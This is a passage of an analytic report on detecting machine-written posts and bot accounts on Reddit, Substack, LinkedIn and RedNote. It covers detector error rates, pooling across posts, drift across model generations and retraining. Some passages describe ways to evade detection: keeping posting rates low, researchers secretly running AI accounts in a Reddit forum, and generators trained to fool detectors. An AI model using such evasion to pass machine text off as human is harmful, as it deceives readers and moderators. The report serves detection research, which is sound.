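La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, examined 51 Reddit forums from 2022 to 2024. They used only texts of at least 250 tokens, which excluded about three quarters of the 38 million comments collected. They counted a comment as machine-written only if Fast-DetectGPT gave it a probability of at least 0.99. By this standard, the highest monthly share in any forum was 8.5%, in r/teenagers in February 2023, while r/politics never exceeded 1.3%. Lowering the cut-off to 0.95 doubled the estimated prevalence, so these figures depend heavily on the cut-off chosen.

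The detector also flagged comments in r/teenagers from before ChatGPT existed. La Cava and colleagues found that these comments were repetitive and lacked punctuation, and they suspect that early text-generation tools wrote them. But teenagers also write this way, and a detector based on token probabilities can misclassify repetitive text as machine-written. If these early flags were errors, some of the later flags in r/teenagers probably were too.

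La Cava and colleagues conclude that about 2% of active users produced all the machine-written text, which makes up around a fifth of those users' comments. Random errors could produce a similar pattern. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.4% of comments at random and every user wrote five long comments, about 2% of users would have a flagged comment, and around a fifth of those users' comments would be flagged, even if nobody had used a machine. To show that a small group relies on AI, researchers would have to find more repeat flags than chance predicts, as in the 2025 admissions data.

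Two detector companies have published larger estimates based on their own browser extensions. *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* (Spero, 2026) covers about a million posts of more than 50 words, seen by Pangram users who agreed to share their scans. Pangram labelled 13.8% of the posts as AI-generated. The share was 4.4% on Reddit and over 40% for LinkedIn posts of more than 250 words. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Mangla and Cui, 2026) reports that GPTZero flagged 18% of posts scanned between July and October 2026. The share was 42% on LinkedIn, 25% on Facebook, 13% on X and about 5% on Reddit.

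The two companies' figures are fairly close for Reddit but less so for LinkedIn. Pangram's figures imply that it flagged about 26% of all the LinkedIn items it scanned. Those items included comments, and the two extensions have different users, so the results need not conflict. Both companies have an interest in showing that machine text is common. Their samples consist of what people who installed a detector saw in their feeds, so posts favoured by a platform's recommendation system are overrepresented.

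All these figures are rates of flagged texts, and estimating the true shares of machine-written text also requires the detectors' error rates. Pangram's figure for Reddit is 4.4%, and the company puts its false positive rate at about 1 in 10,000. If that rate holds for Reddit posts and the detector catches 95% of machine text, the true share is 4.6%. If the false positive rate is the same but the detector catches only 40%, perhaps because posts are short or reworded, the true share is 11%. If it catches 80% but wrongly flags 3% of human posts, the true share is 1.8%.

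Using a detector's own flag rate as the base rate in a PPV calculation makes this problem worse, because false positives inflate that rate and make the detector's flags look more trustworthy. In the last case, only 33% of flagged posts are machine-written, but someone who entered the 4.4% flag rate as the base rate would calculate 55%.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, avoid part of the problem by not labelling any posts. They wanted to know whether machine-written posts had hidden a fall in human ones in forums where people seek practical advice, such as r/legaladvice. They compared the change in these forums' average Fast-DetectGPT score between 2021–22 and 2024–25 with the change in hobby forums such as r/knitting. Any constant error in how the detector scores a forum's regular writers cancels out, as it does in a comparison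 of an account with its own past.

Scores in the advice forums rose by 0.053 relative to the hobby forums. To convert this into a share of posts, Ibrahim and Zaki had GPT-4o write posts to match real titles, and these scored 2.48 higher than human posts on average. The relative rise in machine-written posts is then 0.053/2.48, or 2.1%. The three other models they tried gave 2.8% to 3.4%. These figures measure only how much faster machine text spread in the advice forums than in the hobby forums, so the method would show no change if it spread equally in both. The detector's errors also cancel only if the mix of writers in each forum stays the same.

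The method found no relative rise in machine-written comments, but this is weak evidence because the detectors often could not recognise them. When models wrote replies to real posts, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.79 for GPT-4o and between 0.55 and 0.66 for the other three. Binoculars did better but reached only 0.70 for the newest model. Spero found that Pangram labelled 98.1% of Reddit replies as human. Pangram may also have missed machine-written text, although it is a different kind of detector and Spero attributes the result to Reddit's anti-spam measures.

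Even a perfect count of machine-written texts would not give the share of machine-run accounts. If 4% of posts are machine-written, they could all come from 4% of accounts that post nothing else, or from 40% of accounts that use a model for one post in ten. In the first case, a platform could require many flagged posts before flagging an account. In the second, that rule would miss nearly all the people using a model, and the platform would first have to decide whether they had done anything wrong.

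### What Reddit and Substack judge

Substack, a newsletter platform, checks individual texts. In July 2026 its chief executive, Chris Best, announced that readers could have Pangram scan any post, note, reply or comment of more than 100 words published from then on. The scan estimates how much of the text was written by hand or with AI assistance. Substack shows the result "only to those who request it", according to the announcement as quoted in Racket News' *On Substack's New AI-Spotting Tool*. The platform has not announced a score for writers or a penalty.

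Readers can still pool the results themselves, and someone who scans a writer's archive until the first suspicious result is applying the any-hit rule. A scan that also reports AI assistance resembles Pangram's broader label, which wrongly flagged 1.6% of the admissions essays from 2021. If that rate applied to newsletters, a writer with fifty posts written without AI would have a 55% chance of at least one false flag. With a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance would be 0.5%. How to interpret a single hit therefore depends on which label the scan returned and how many posts the reader checked.

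People also tend to treat a result about a text as a result about its writer. Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, says in CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026) that "we're detecting whether something is an android or a human". The scanner does not test that, since a person can publish machine-written text and a bot can repost human writing. Centers argues in *Can you trust a machine to decide if a human wrote this?* (2026) that an unexplained score is not proof of authorship and that the feature encourages readers to treat every writer as a suspect.

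LinkedIn has chosen a milder use of text-level detection. According to Spero, an executive announced that the company would detect AI-generated posts with its own algorithm and show them to fewer people. A writer whose post is wrongly flagged would then lose some readers but not face a public accusation. But a writer whose posts are often misclassified would keep losing readers and might never find out why.

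Reddit mainly judges accounts, and it looks at how they behave. In March 2026 it announced that it would ask some accounts to prove that a person is behind them, based on suspicious behaviour such as how fast they post. Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods* quotes the company saying this "will be rare and will not apply to most users". People can respond with a passkey, a login method that uses a fingerprint, face scan or PIN on their own device. Reddit may restrict accounts that fail, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. Automated accounts that follow the rules carry an "[App]" label.

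Writing with AI does not break Reddit's sitewide rules (Slashdot, *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements*, 2026), though individual communities can forbid it. Reddit therefore looks for accounts that no person is operating, rather than accounts whose posts a language model wrote. Someone who copies every comment from ChatGPT by hand should pass the check, and a program that automatically posts human-written advertisements should fail it.

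The company described further measures in a July 2026 statement quoted by Social Media Today. "We look at signals right when an account is created", it said, so that it can stop suspicious accounts before they post. It uses language models to find coordinated fake behaviour among the remaining accounts. Signals from account creation are available before there is any text to pool, so they also work against operators who spread their output over many new accounts. A platform could also use evidence of coordination to decide which accounts' text to pool.

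Behavioural signals are useful mainly because their errors have different causes from a text detector's. Someone whose prose resembles a model's has no more reason than anyone else to post at inhuman speed. On the invented platform from earlier, 0.2% of accounts are machines, and the detector often flags one person in 200. The ten-hit rule flags 2,000 machines and about 4,800 people, for a PPV of 29%. Suppose that half of machine accounts and 1% of people also show some suspicious behaviour, whatever their writing style. If the platform requires both ten hits and suspicious behaviour, it flags 1,000 machines and about 48 people, and the PPV rises to 95%. Analysing more posts could not have raised it this much, because the detector would keep flagging these people at the same rate.

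In exchange, the platform misses half of the machine accounts. The calculation also assumes that style and behaviour are unrelated among people, which may not be true for everyone. A person who writes in another program, uses it to correct the language and then pastes in several posts at once might look suspicious in both style and behaviour. A platform would have to test this assumption on accounts it knows to be human.

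Operators can also change how their accounts behave. In an experiment on persuasion, university researchers secretly ran AI accounts in a Reddit debate forum. Some of the accounts had their posts hidden from other users within weeks, but 13 remained active. Together, those 13 posted only 10 to 15 comments a day, in a forum that received about 7,000. At roughly one comment per account per day, their posting speed would not reveal them. Spero similarly argues that limits on posting volume do little to stop machine-written top-level posts on Reddit, because there are fewer top-level posts than replies. Pangram flagged 11.6% of top-level posts, compared with 1.9% of replies.

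Volunteer moderators on Reddit can have less evidence about an account than Reddit's own systems do. They made more than half of all removals in the second half of 2025, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026). Users can now hide their posting history, which protects honest users' privacy, but PPC Land's *Reddit at 21* reports that moderators have complained of bot networks exploiting this. Reddit's systems can still see the whole account. A moderator who cannot may have to decide from one or two comments, which pushes moderators back towards text-level detection.

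Reddit has published figures on its removals, including about 100,000 accounts a day, according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality*. These figures do not show how many of the accounts were machine-run. The human checks could help Reddit find out if it sent the same request to a random sample of ordinary accounts and compared their pass rate with that of suspected accounts. The comparison would be imperfect, because some people would abandon their account rather than verify it and some operators would complete the check by hand, but it would give Reddit an estimate of its PPV that does not depend on a text detector.

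## Studies over time: new models and changing human writing

An account that posts once a week takes almost a year to produce fifty posts. During that year, its owner may switch to a newer language model, and the way people write may change too. A detector that worked on the first posts can then fail on the last ones, a loss of accuracy known as drift.

### Old detectors and new models

*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) measures how well detectors trained only on earlier model versions recognise scientific abstracts rewritten by later ones. At a 5% false positive rate, the detectors caught 57.9% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 14.0% of those by Muse-Glimmer. At a 0.5% rate, they caught 19.0% and 2.2%. Detection rates dropped at the boundaries between model generations, so a detector can look stable through several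 small updates and then fail at the next major release.

Pooling could make up for some of this loss. Suppose an author has 50 abstracts and the errors are independent. At the 0.5% threshold, requiring three flags would catch 99.8% of authors who always use GPT-5 but only 10% of those who always use Muse-Glimmer, and it would wrongly flag 0.2% of honest authors. At the 5% threshold, requiring eight flags would catch 40% of the Muse-Glimmer users and wrongly flag 0.3% of honest authors. A strict threshold makes sense for single texts, but it discards weak evidence that pooling could use. However, few scientists write 50 abstracts before the next generation of models arrives.

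*Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift in trained detectors. The detectors were trained on one version each of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama, then tested on three later versions of each. The GPT models ran from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6-terra, and the Claude models from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5. Given a title or similar details, each model wrote news articles, encyclopedia entries, abstracts or product reviews of 90 to 220 words. A harder test also changed the kind of text and the instructions. The table shows the share of machine texts the detectors caught at a 1% false positive rate.

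| Detector | Same model versions | Later versions | Later versions, new kinds of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 17.3% | 13.1% | 13.4% |
| Binoculars | 26.1% | 19.8% | 11.8% |
| DeTeCtive (trained) | 100.0% | 99.8% | 93.5% |
| DA-MTL (trained) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.1% |

The difference between the two studies probably comes from the task. An abstract rewritten by a model keeps much of the human author's content and structure, whereas text generated from a headline comes almost entirely from the model. Ko and colleagues also trained on about 150,000 machine texts from five model families, which gives a detector more chance to learn what models have in common. Their experiment included no attempts to evade detection.

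Results for models from the second half of 2026 also differ. *SnapJudge* (2026) describes detectors for math-heavy scientific text. Its researchers added tests of GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, which came out while they were preparing the paper. Pangram 4 labelled at most a quarter of the new models' passages as AI or mixed, and the researchers' own detectors also did clearly worse on them than on older models. The researchers had set the threshold to flag only 0.005% of human passages, a hundred times stricter than the strictest threshold in the study of abstracts, which may partly explain the low detection rates.

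*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) reports no such loss for fiction. It tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol as detectors on 200 stories that appeared after both models' training had ended. They identified who had written these stories about as well as they did for older fiction. But the two models had themselves written the prose of half the stories, so the test does not show how well they would recognise their successors' writing.

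Language models used as detectors also become outdated. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) compared three generations of models. The oldest caught only 16–18% of machine texts while flagging 13% of human ones, so they did barely better than guessing. The newest generation did much better, but most of its models missed more texts from their own generation of models (13.4% on average) than from earlier ones.

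### Peer reviews by unfamiliar models

A detector might keep working when models change if it looks at what a text says as well as its style. Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026) found in *Sem-Detect* that different models tend to make the same points when they review the same paper, while human reviewers raise more unusual ones. Their detector splits a review into claims and measures how closely each one matches the claims in three machine-written reviews of that paper. It combines these similarities with token statistics to classify the review as human-written, machine-polished or fully machine-written.

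Sem-Detect caught 91% of fully machine-written reviews from the model families in its training data, but 67% of those from unfamiliar families, including Claude Sonnet 4. It labeled most of the reviews it missed as machine-polished, and when it labeled a review as fully machine-written, it was right 97% of the time. A conference that permits polishing would therefore miss more offenders when reviewers switched to an unfamiliar model, but would not necessarily accuse more innocent reviewers.

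*PeerReveal* (Li, Duarte and Li, 2026) replaces Sem-Detect's summary measures with a neural network that learns how individual claims relate to each other. The table compares the two methods after the same training, using the average F1 over the three categories.

| Test reviews | Sem-Detect | PeerReveal |
|---|---|---|
| Same models and prompts as in training | 84.1 | 96.0 |
| New models | 71.6 | 93.1 |
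| New models and prompts | 69.2 | 88.0 |
| New reviewing procedures | 34.4 | 48.1 |

A new reviewing procedure reduced PeerReveal's performance far more than a new model did. In one such procedure, the model had to pick a result, consider other explanations for it and only then form a judgement. Li and colleagues chose these procedures by automatically searching for ones that detectors miss, so the last row shows difficult cases rather than typical ones. After they added reviews designed to evade detection to the training data, PeerReveal caught 60.8% of machine-written reviews at a 1% false positive rate on a wider test set that included life and social sciences. Fast-DetectGPT caught 19.2% and Binoculars caught none.

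### Which traces last

Researchers call the recurring traces that identify a particular model its fingerprint. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell apart models from eight families, where guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Accuracy was 81% on the original responses and 56% after a language model had paraphrased them and the researchers had removed formatting, capital letters and punctuation. Accuracy based on layout and other structural clues fell from 52% to 23%, while accuracy based on word choice fell less, from 80% to 54%.

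Successive versions of a model can be hard to tell apart. The classifier distinguished Llama 3.1 from Llama 3.3 of the same size 66% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. For Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, it reached 72%. A detector trained on one version should therefore recognise much of the next version's style, but less after a major release. This fits the losses between model generations in the study of abstracts.

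Ko and colleagues tested directly how long fingerprints last. Their method, ATLAS, adapts one language model separately to each family's writing. For each token in a new text, it compares the probability p(k) under family k's adaptation with the probabilities under the others. In its simplest form, the token's score for family k is

r(k) = the product, over every other family j, of min(p(k) / p(j), 1).

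ATLAS averages these scores over the text and picks the family with the highest average. Because no token can score above 1, a few extreme tokens cannot determine the result. ATLAS identified the right family for 99.7% of texts by the versions it had trained on, but for only 84.3% of texts by later versions. The best competing method reached 72.0%. ATLAS attributed a third of the texts by later Gemini versions to Claude. Signs of machine authorship thus lasted longer than signs of a particular family. A platform that links accounts by their model's fingerprint would need to update its tools more often than one that only checks whether a machine wrote the text.

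A new model can also have the same fingerprint as an older one, because companies sometimes train one model on the output of another, called the teacher. ATLAS identified the teacher's family for all six such models whose teacher was known. Shared fingerprints should help a detector recognise a model from a new company, but they make fingerprints weaker evidence of which company's model an account uses.

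Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote the Book?*, tested attribution on whole books averaging 49,000 words. They trained each method on nine models and tested it on a tenth, which it should have attributed to none of the nine. Trained text classifiers scored about 0.95 on familiar models but between 0.28 and 0.49 on the unfamiliar one. Shetty and colleagues' own method uses GPT-2 to measure how uncertain each next token in a book is, and maps how that uncertainty changes from token to token. Its best version scored 0.58 on the unfamiliar model, but results varied so much between data splits that its lead is doubtful. The method needs at least 10,000 tokens, or about 170 posts of 60 tokens.

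The evidence does not clearly favour detectors based on writing style or those based on token statistics. DeTeCtive, which learns a representation of writing style, lost almost nothing when Ko and colleagues switched to later model versions, while Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT each lost about a quarter of their detections. But of the three, only DeTeCtive had trained on similar texts. *WaveDetect* (2026) reports the opposite pattern on successive versions of older models. Across versions of GPT-4o, Fast-DetectGPT averaged an AUROC of 0.76 and varied by up to 0.07, while a RoBERTa classifier averaged 0.62 and varied by up to 0.15. A fair test would give both kinds of detector the same training data, follow them through several model generations at a fixed false positive rate, and include text reworded to evade them.

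### Changes in human writing

Long-term studies of social media have to separate a rise in machine text from changes in human writing. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied one detector to 2.4 million posts from 2022 to 2024.

| Platform | Flagged in January 2022 | Flagged at the end of the study | False positive rate on human text |
|---|---|---|---|
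| Medium | 1.77% | 37.03% | 1.82% |
| Quora | 2.06% | 38.95% | 1.36% |
| Reddit | 1.31% | 2.45% | 1.70% |

Changes in human writing could not plausibly explain rises as large as those on Medium and Quora. On Reddit, however, the final figure is only 0.75 points above the false positive rate. If human writing had changed enough to raise that rate from 1.70% to 2.45%, the whole apparent increase in machine text could be false. The detector's training data labelled human posts as machine-written if a model had polished them, so the figures for Medium and Quora include posts that people drafted themselves.

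Words that language models favour became more common on these platforms as the flagged share rose. Machine-written posts alone could explain this increase, but people who read a lot of machine text may also pick up its vocabulary, which would gradually make their own posts look more machine-like. Supervised essays or recordings of unscripted speech could separate the two explanations.

*Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) tested detectors on human abstracts from 2010 to 2020, before chatbots influenced human writing, and on machine-written counterparts. Changes in human language misled ordinary trained detectors, but detectors that adapted to unlabelled texts from the year in question did better. The ordinary detectors also estimated an increase in machine use more than three times as large as an adaptive detector did. Pangram's estimate was close to the adaptive detector's, so a large commercial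 detector may be able to handle such changes, at least for now.

In *RedNote-Vibe*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied posts on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, also called RedNote, from January 2020 to July 2025. They trained a detector on posts from before ChatGPT and on imitations of those posts by 17 models. The share of posts it flagged rose by about 0.36 percentage points a month over the last 600 days of that period. The rise paused or reversed at times when the platform acted against machine-written content.

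The detector relies on 31 features, such as rhythm, emotion and small imperfections. When Li and colleagues left OpenAI's o3 out of the training data, the detector still attributed 56% of that model's posts to the right company, compared with 25% for a BERT classifier. The gap was much smaller for Gemini 2.5, with 58% for the detector and 52% for BERT.

In the same study, the detector placed 68.7% of 829 authors with at least four posts in a group that wrote without AI, 27.7% in a group that relied on it entirely, and only 3.5% in a group that mixed the two. Yet in tests it misjudged about one post in ten. If those errors were independent, about a third of people who wrote four posts by hand would have at least one flagged and would appear to be mixed. The errors therefore probably cluster by author, as they would if each writer had a constant offset. If so, some of the authors who seem to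 rely entirely on AI may be people whose style the detector consistently misclassifies. A lower error rate on real posts, or group boundaries that allow an occasional flagged post, could also explain the small mixed group.

### Comparing accounts with their own past in practice

Comparing an account's recent posts with its own earlier ones cancels any constant offset. The platform or school first needs a baseline of posts that the owner certainly wrote. Posts from before December 2022 are the safest choice, but fewer accounts have them every year. A student who started university in 2026 was about 14 when ChatGPT was released, so schoolwork from before the release is a poor guide to how that student writes now. A school would need recent supervised essays instead.

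The next step is to score the old and new posts with the same version of the detector. If the company retrains its detector between the two periods, an honest writer's score can jump even though the writing has not changed. The platform should keep the old posts, not just their scores, and rescore them after every update. It should also compare posts of similar length and on similar subjects, since both affect the score.

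To set the alarm rate, the platform needs to know how much people's scores change on their own. It could take several hundred accounts with posts from both 2018 and 2021, calculate the change in each account's average score, and set the threshold above 99% of those changes. Each account should contribute as many posts, over as long a gap, as the accounts under examination. The threshold then allows for ordinary changes in topic and skill.

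Repeated checks need a stricter threshold. A platform that tests every account monthly at a 1% false positive rate would flag up to 30% of honest accounts within three years if the errors were independent. To keep the three-year total at 1%, each monthly check would need a false positive rate of about 0.03%.

Accounts from 2018 and 2021 cannot show how people's writing has changed since ChatGPT. In the invented population from the theory section, with fifty posts in each period, a threshold of 0.47 flags 1% of people who keep writing by hand. If the spread of machine vocabulary raised everyone's score by 0.2, a fifth of the gap between human and machine averages, the same threshold would flag 9% of these people. With 200 posts in each period, the threshold would fall to 0.23 and the rate would rise to 37%, because more posts make the detector more sensitive to the shared change. The platform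 could subtract the average change among similar accounts, much as Ibrahim and Zaki compared advice forums with hobby forums. But if many of those accounts have also started using language models, this would subtract part of the effect the platform is looking for.

A fixed baseline becomes less relevant as the owner's writing changes. A rolling baseline, such as the previous year's posts, avoids this problem but makes a gradual switch to machine writing harder to detect. Suppose accounts in the invented population increase their machine-written share by 25 percentage points each year. A rolling baseline would catch about 21% of them at the first yearly check. A fixed baseline would still catch 77% once the switch was complete, as calculated earlier.

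Comparing an account's writing with its past writing misses accounts that a machine has run from the start, and an alarm shows only that the writing has changed, not why. If someone sells an old account, the new owner's posts will differ from the baseline whether a person or a machine writes them. The writing may also change when a company hands its account to a new employee, or when a student starts using an editor or a grammar program that the school allows. The platform could require both a change from the account's past and a high score compared with people in general. This would clear some honest writers whose style has changed, but it would miss machines that write in an unusually human way.

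A platform could test the method on accounts whose posts all date from before ChatGPT. Comparing two periods of genuine posts would measure the false alarm rate, and replacing the later posts with machine imitations of the same author would measure the detection rate. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* suggests training generators on each user's message history to imitate them more closely. The test should include such generators because they are meant to reduce the difference that the method relies on.

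### Retraining and its delay

Developers can retrain their detectors on new models, and they may not need much new data. The SnapJudge researchers added 269 passages by GPT-6 and 881 by Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.5% of each detector's training data, and detection of both models clearly improved.

Large platforms can retrain detectors routinely. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models*, describe a system that continuously collects varied social media data and uses it to train a compact model. They deployed it to help recommend posts and saw users engage more. This shows that a platform can run such a detector at scale, but the system mainly targets machine-made images and videos, so it is weak evidence about how well retraining would keep up with machine-written text.

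Even frequent retraining leaves a gap after each model release. Suppose a major model appears every six months, and a platform needs six weeks to collect text from it, retrain the detector and check the false positive rate. An operator who always switches to the new model on release day would be using a model the detector was not trained on for almost a quarter of the time.

How much this matters depends on how soon someone has to act on the result. A teacher has to grade an essay within days and cannot wait for the next version of the detector. A platform can keep an account's posts and rescore them later, so an operator who escapes detection in March may lose the account in May. Rescoring helps with long-lived accounts, but it comes too late against a two-week campaign before an election. The platform also has to count each rescoring as another check when it sets the alarm rate.

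Adding new machine text does not correct for changes in human writing. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) set its detectors' thresholds to flag 1% of human text from benchmarks, but the detectors flagged more than 1% of web pages from before modern chatbots. To set the threshold properly, a developer needs recent text known to be written by people, which *Hitting a Moving Target* notes is hard to obtain. Text from the open web no longer qualifies because some of it is machine-written, and a detector trained with all of it labeled as human learns to miss machine text.

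Adversaries can retrain too. Li and colleagues trained small generators to evade a group of detectors, including an early version of PeerReveal, and then trained the final PeerReveal on the generators' output. At a 5% false positive rate, the final detector still missed 49% of the generators' acceptable reviews, though it missed none of those they wrote before evasion training. Li and colleagues propose repeating the cycle by training new generators against each new detector. A detector's developer can do this only with its own generators, not with an operator's private one.
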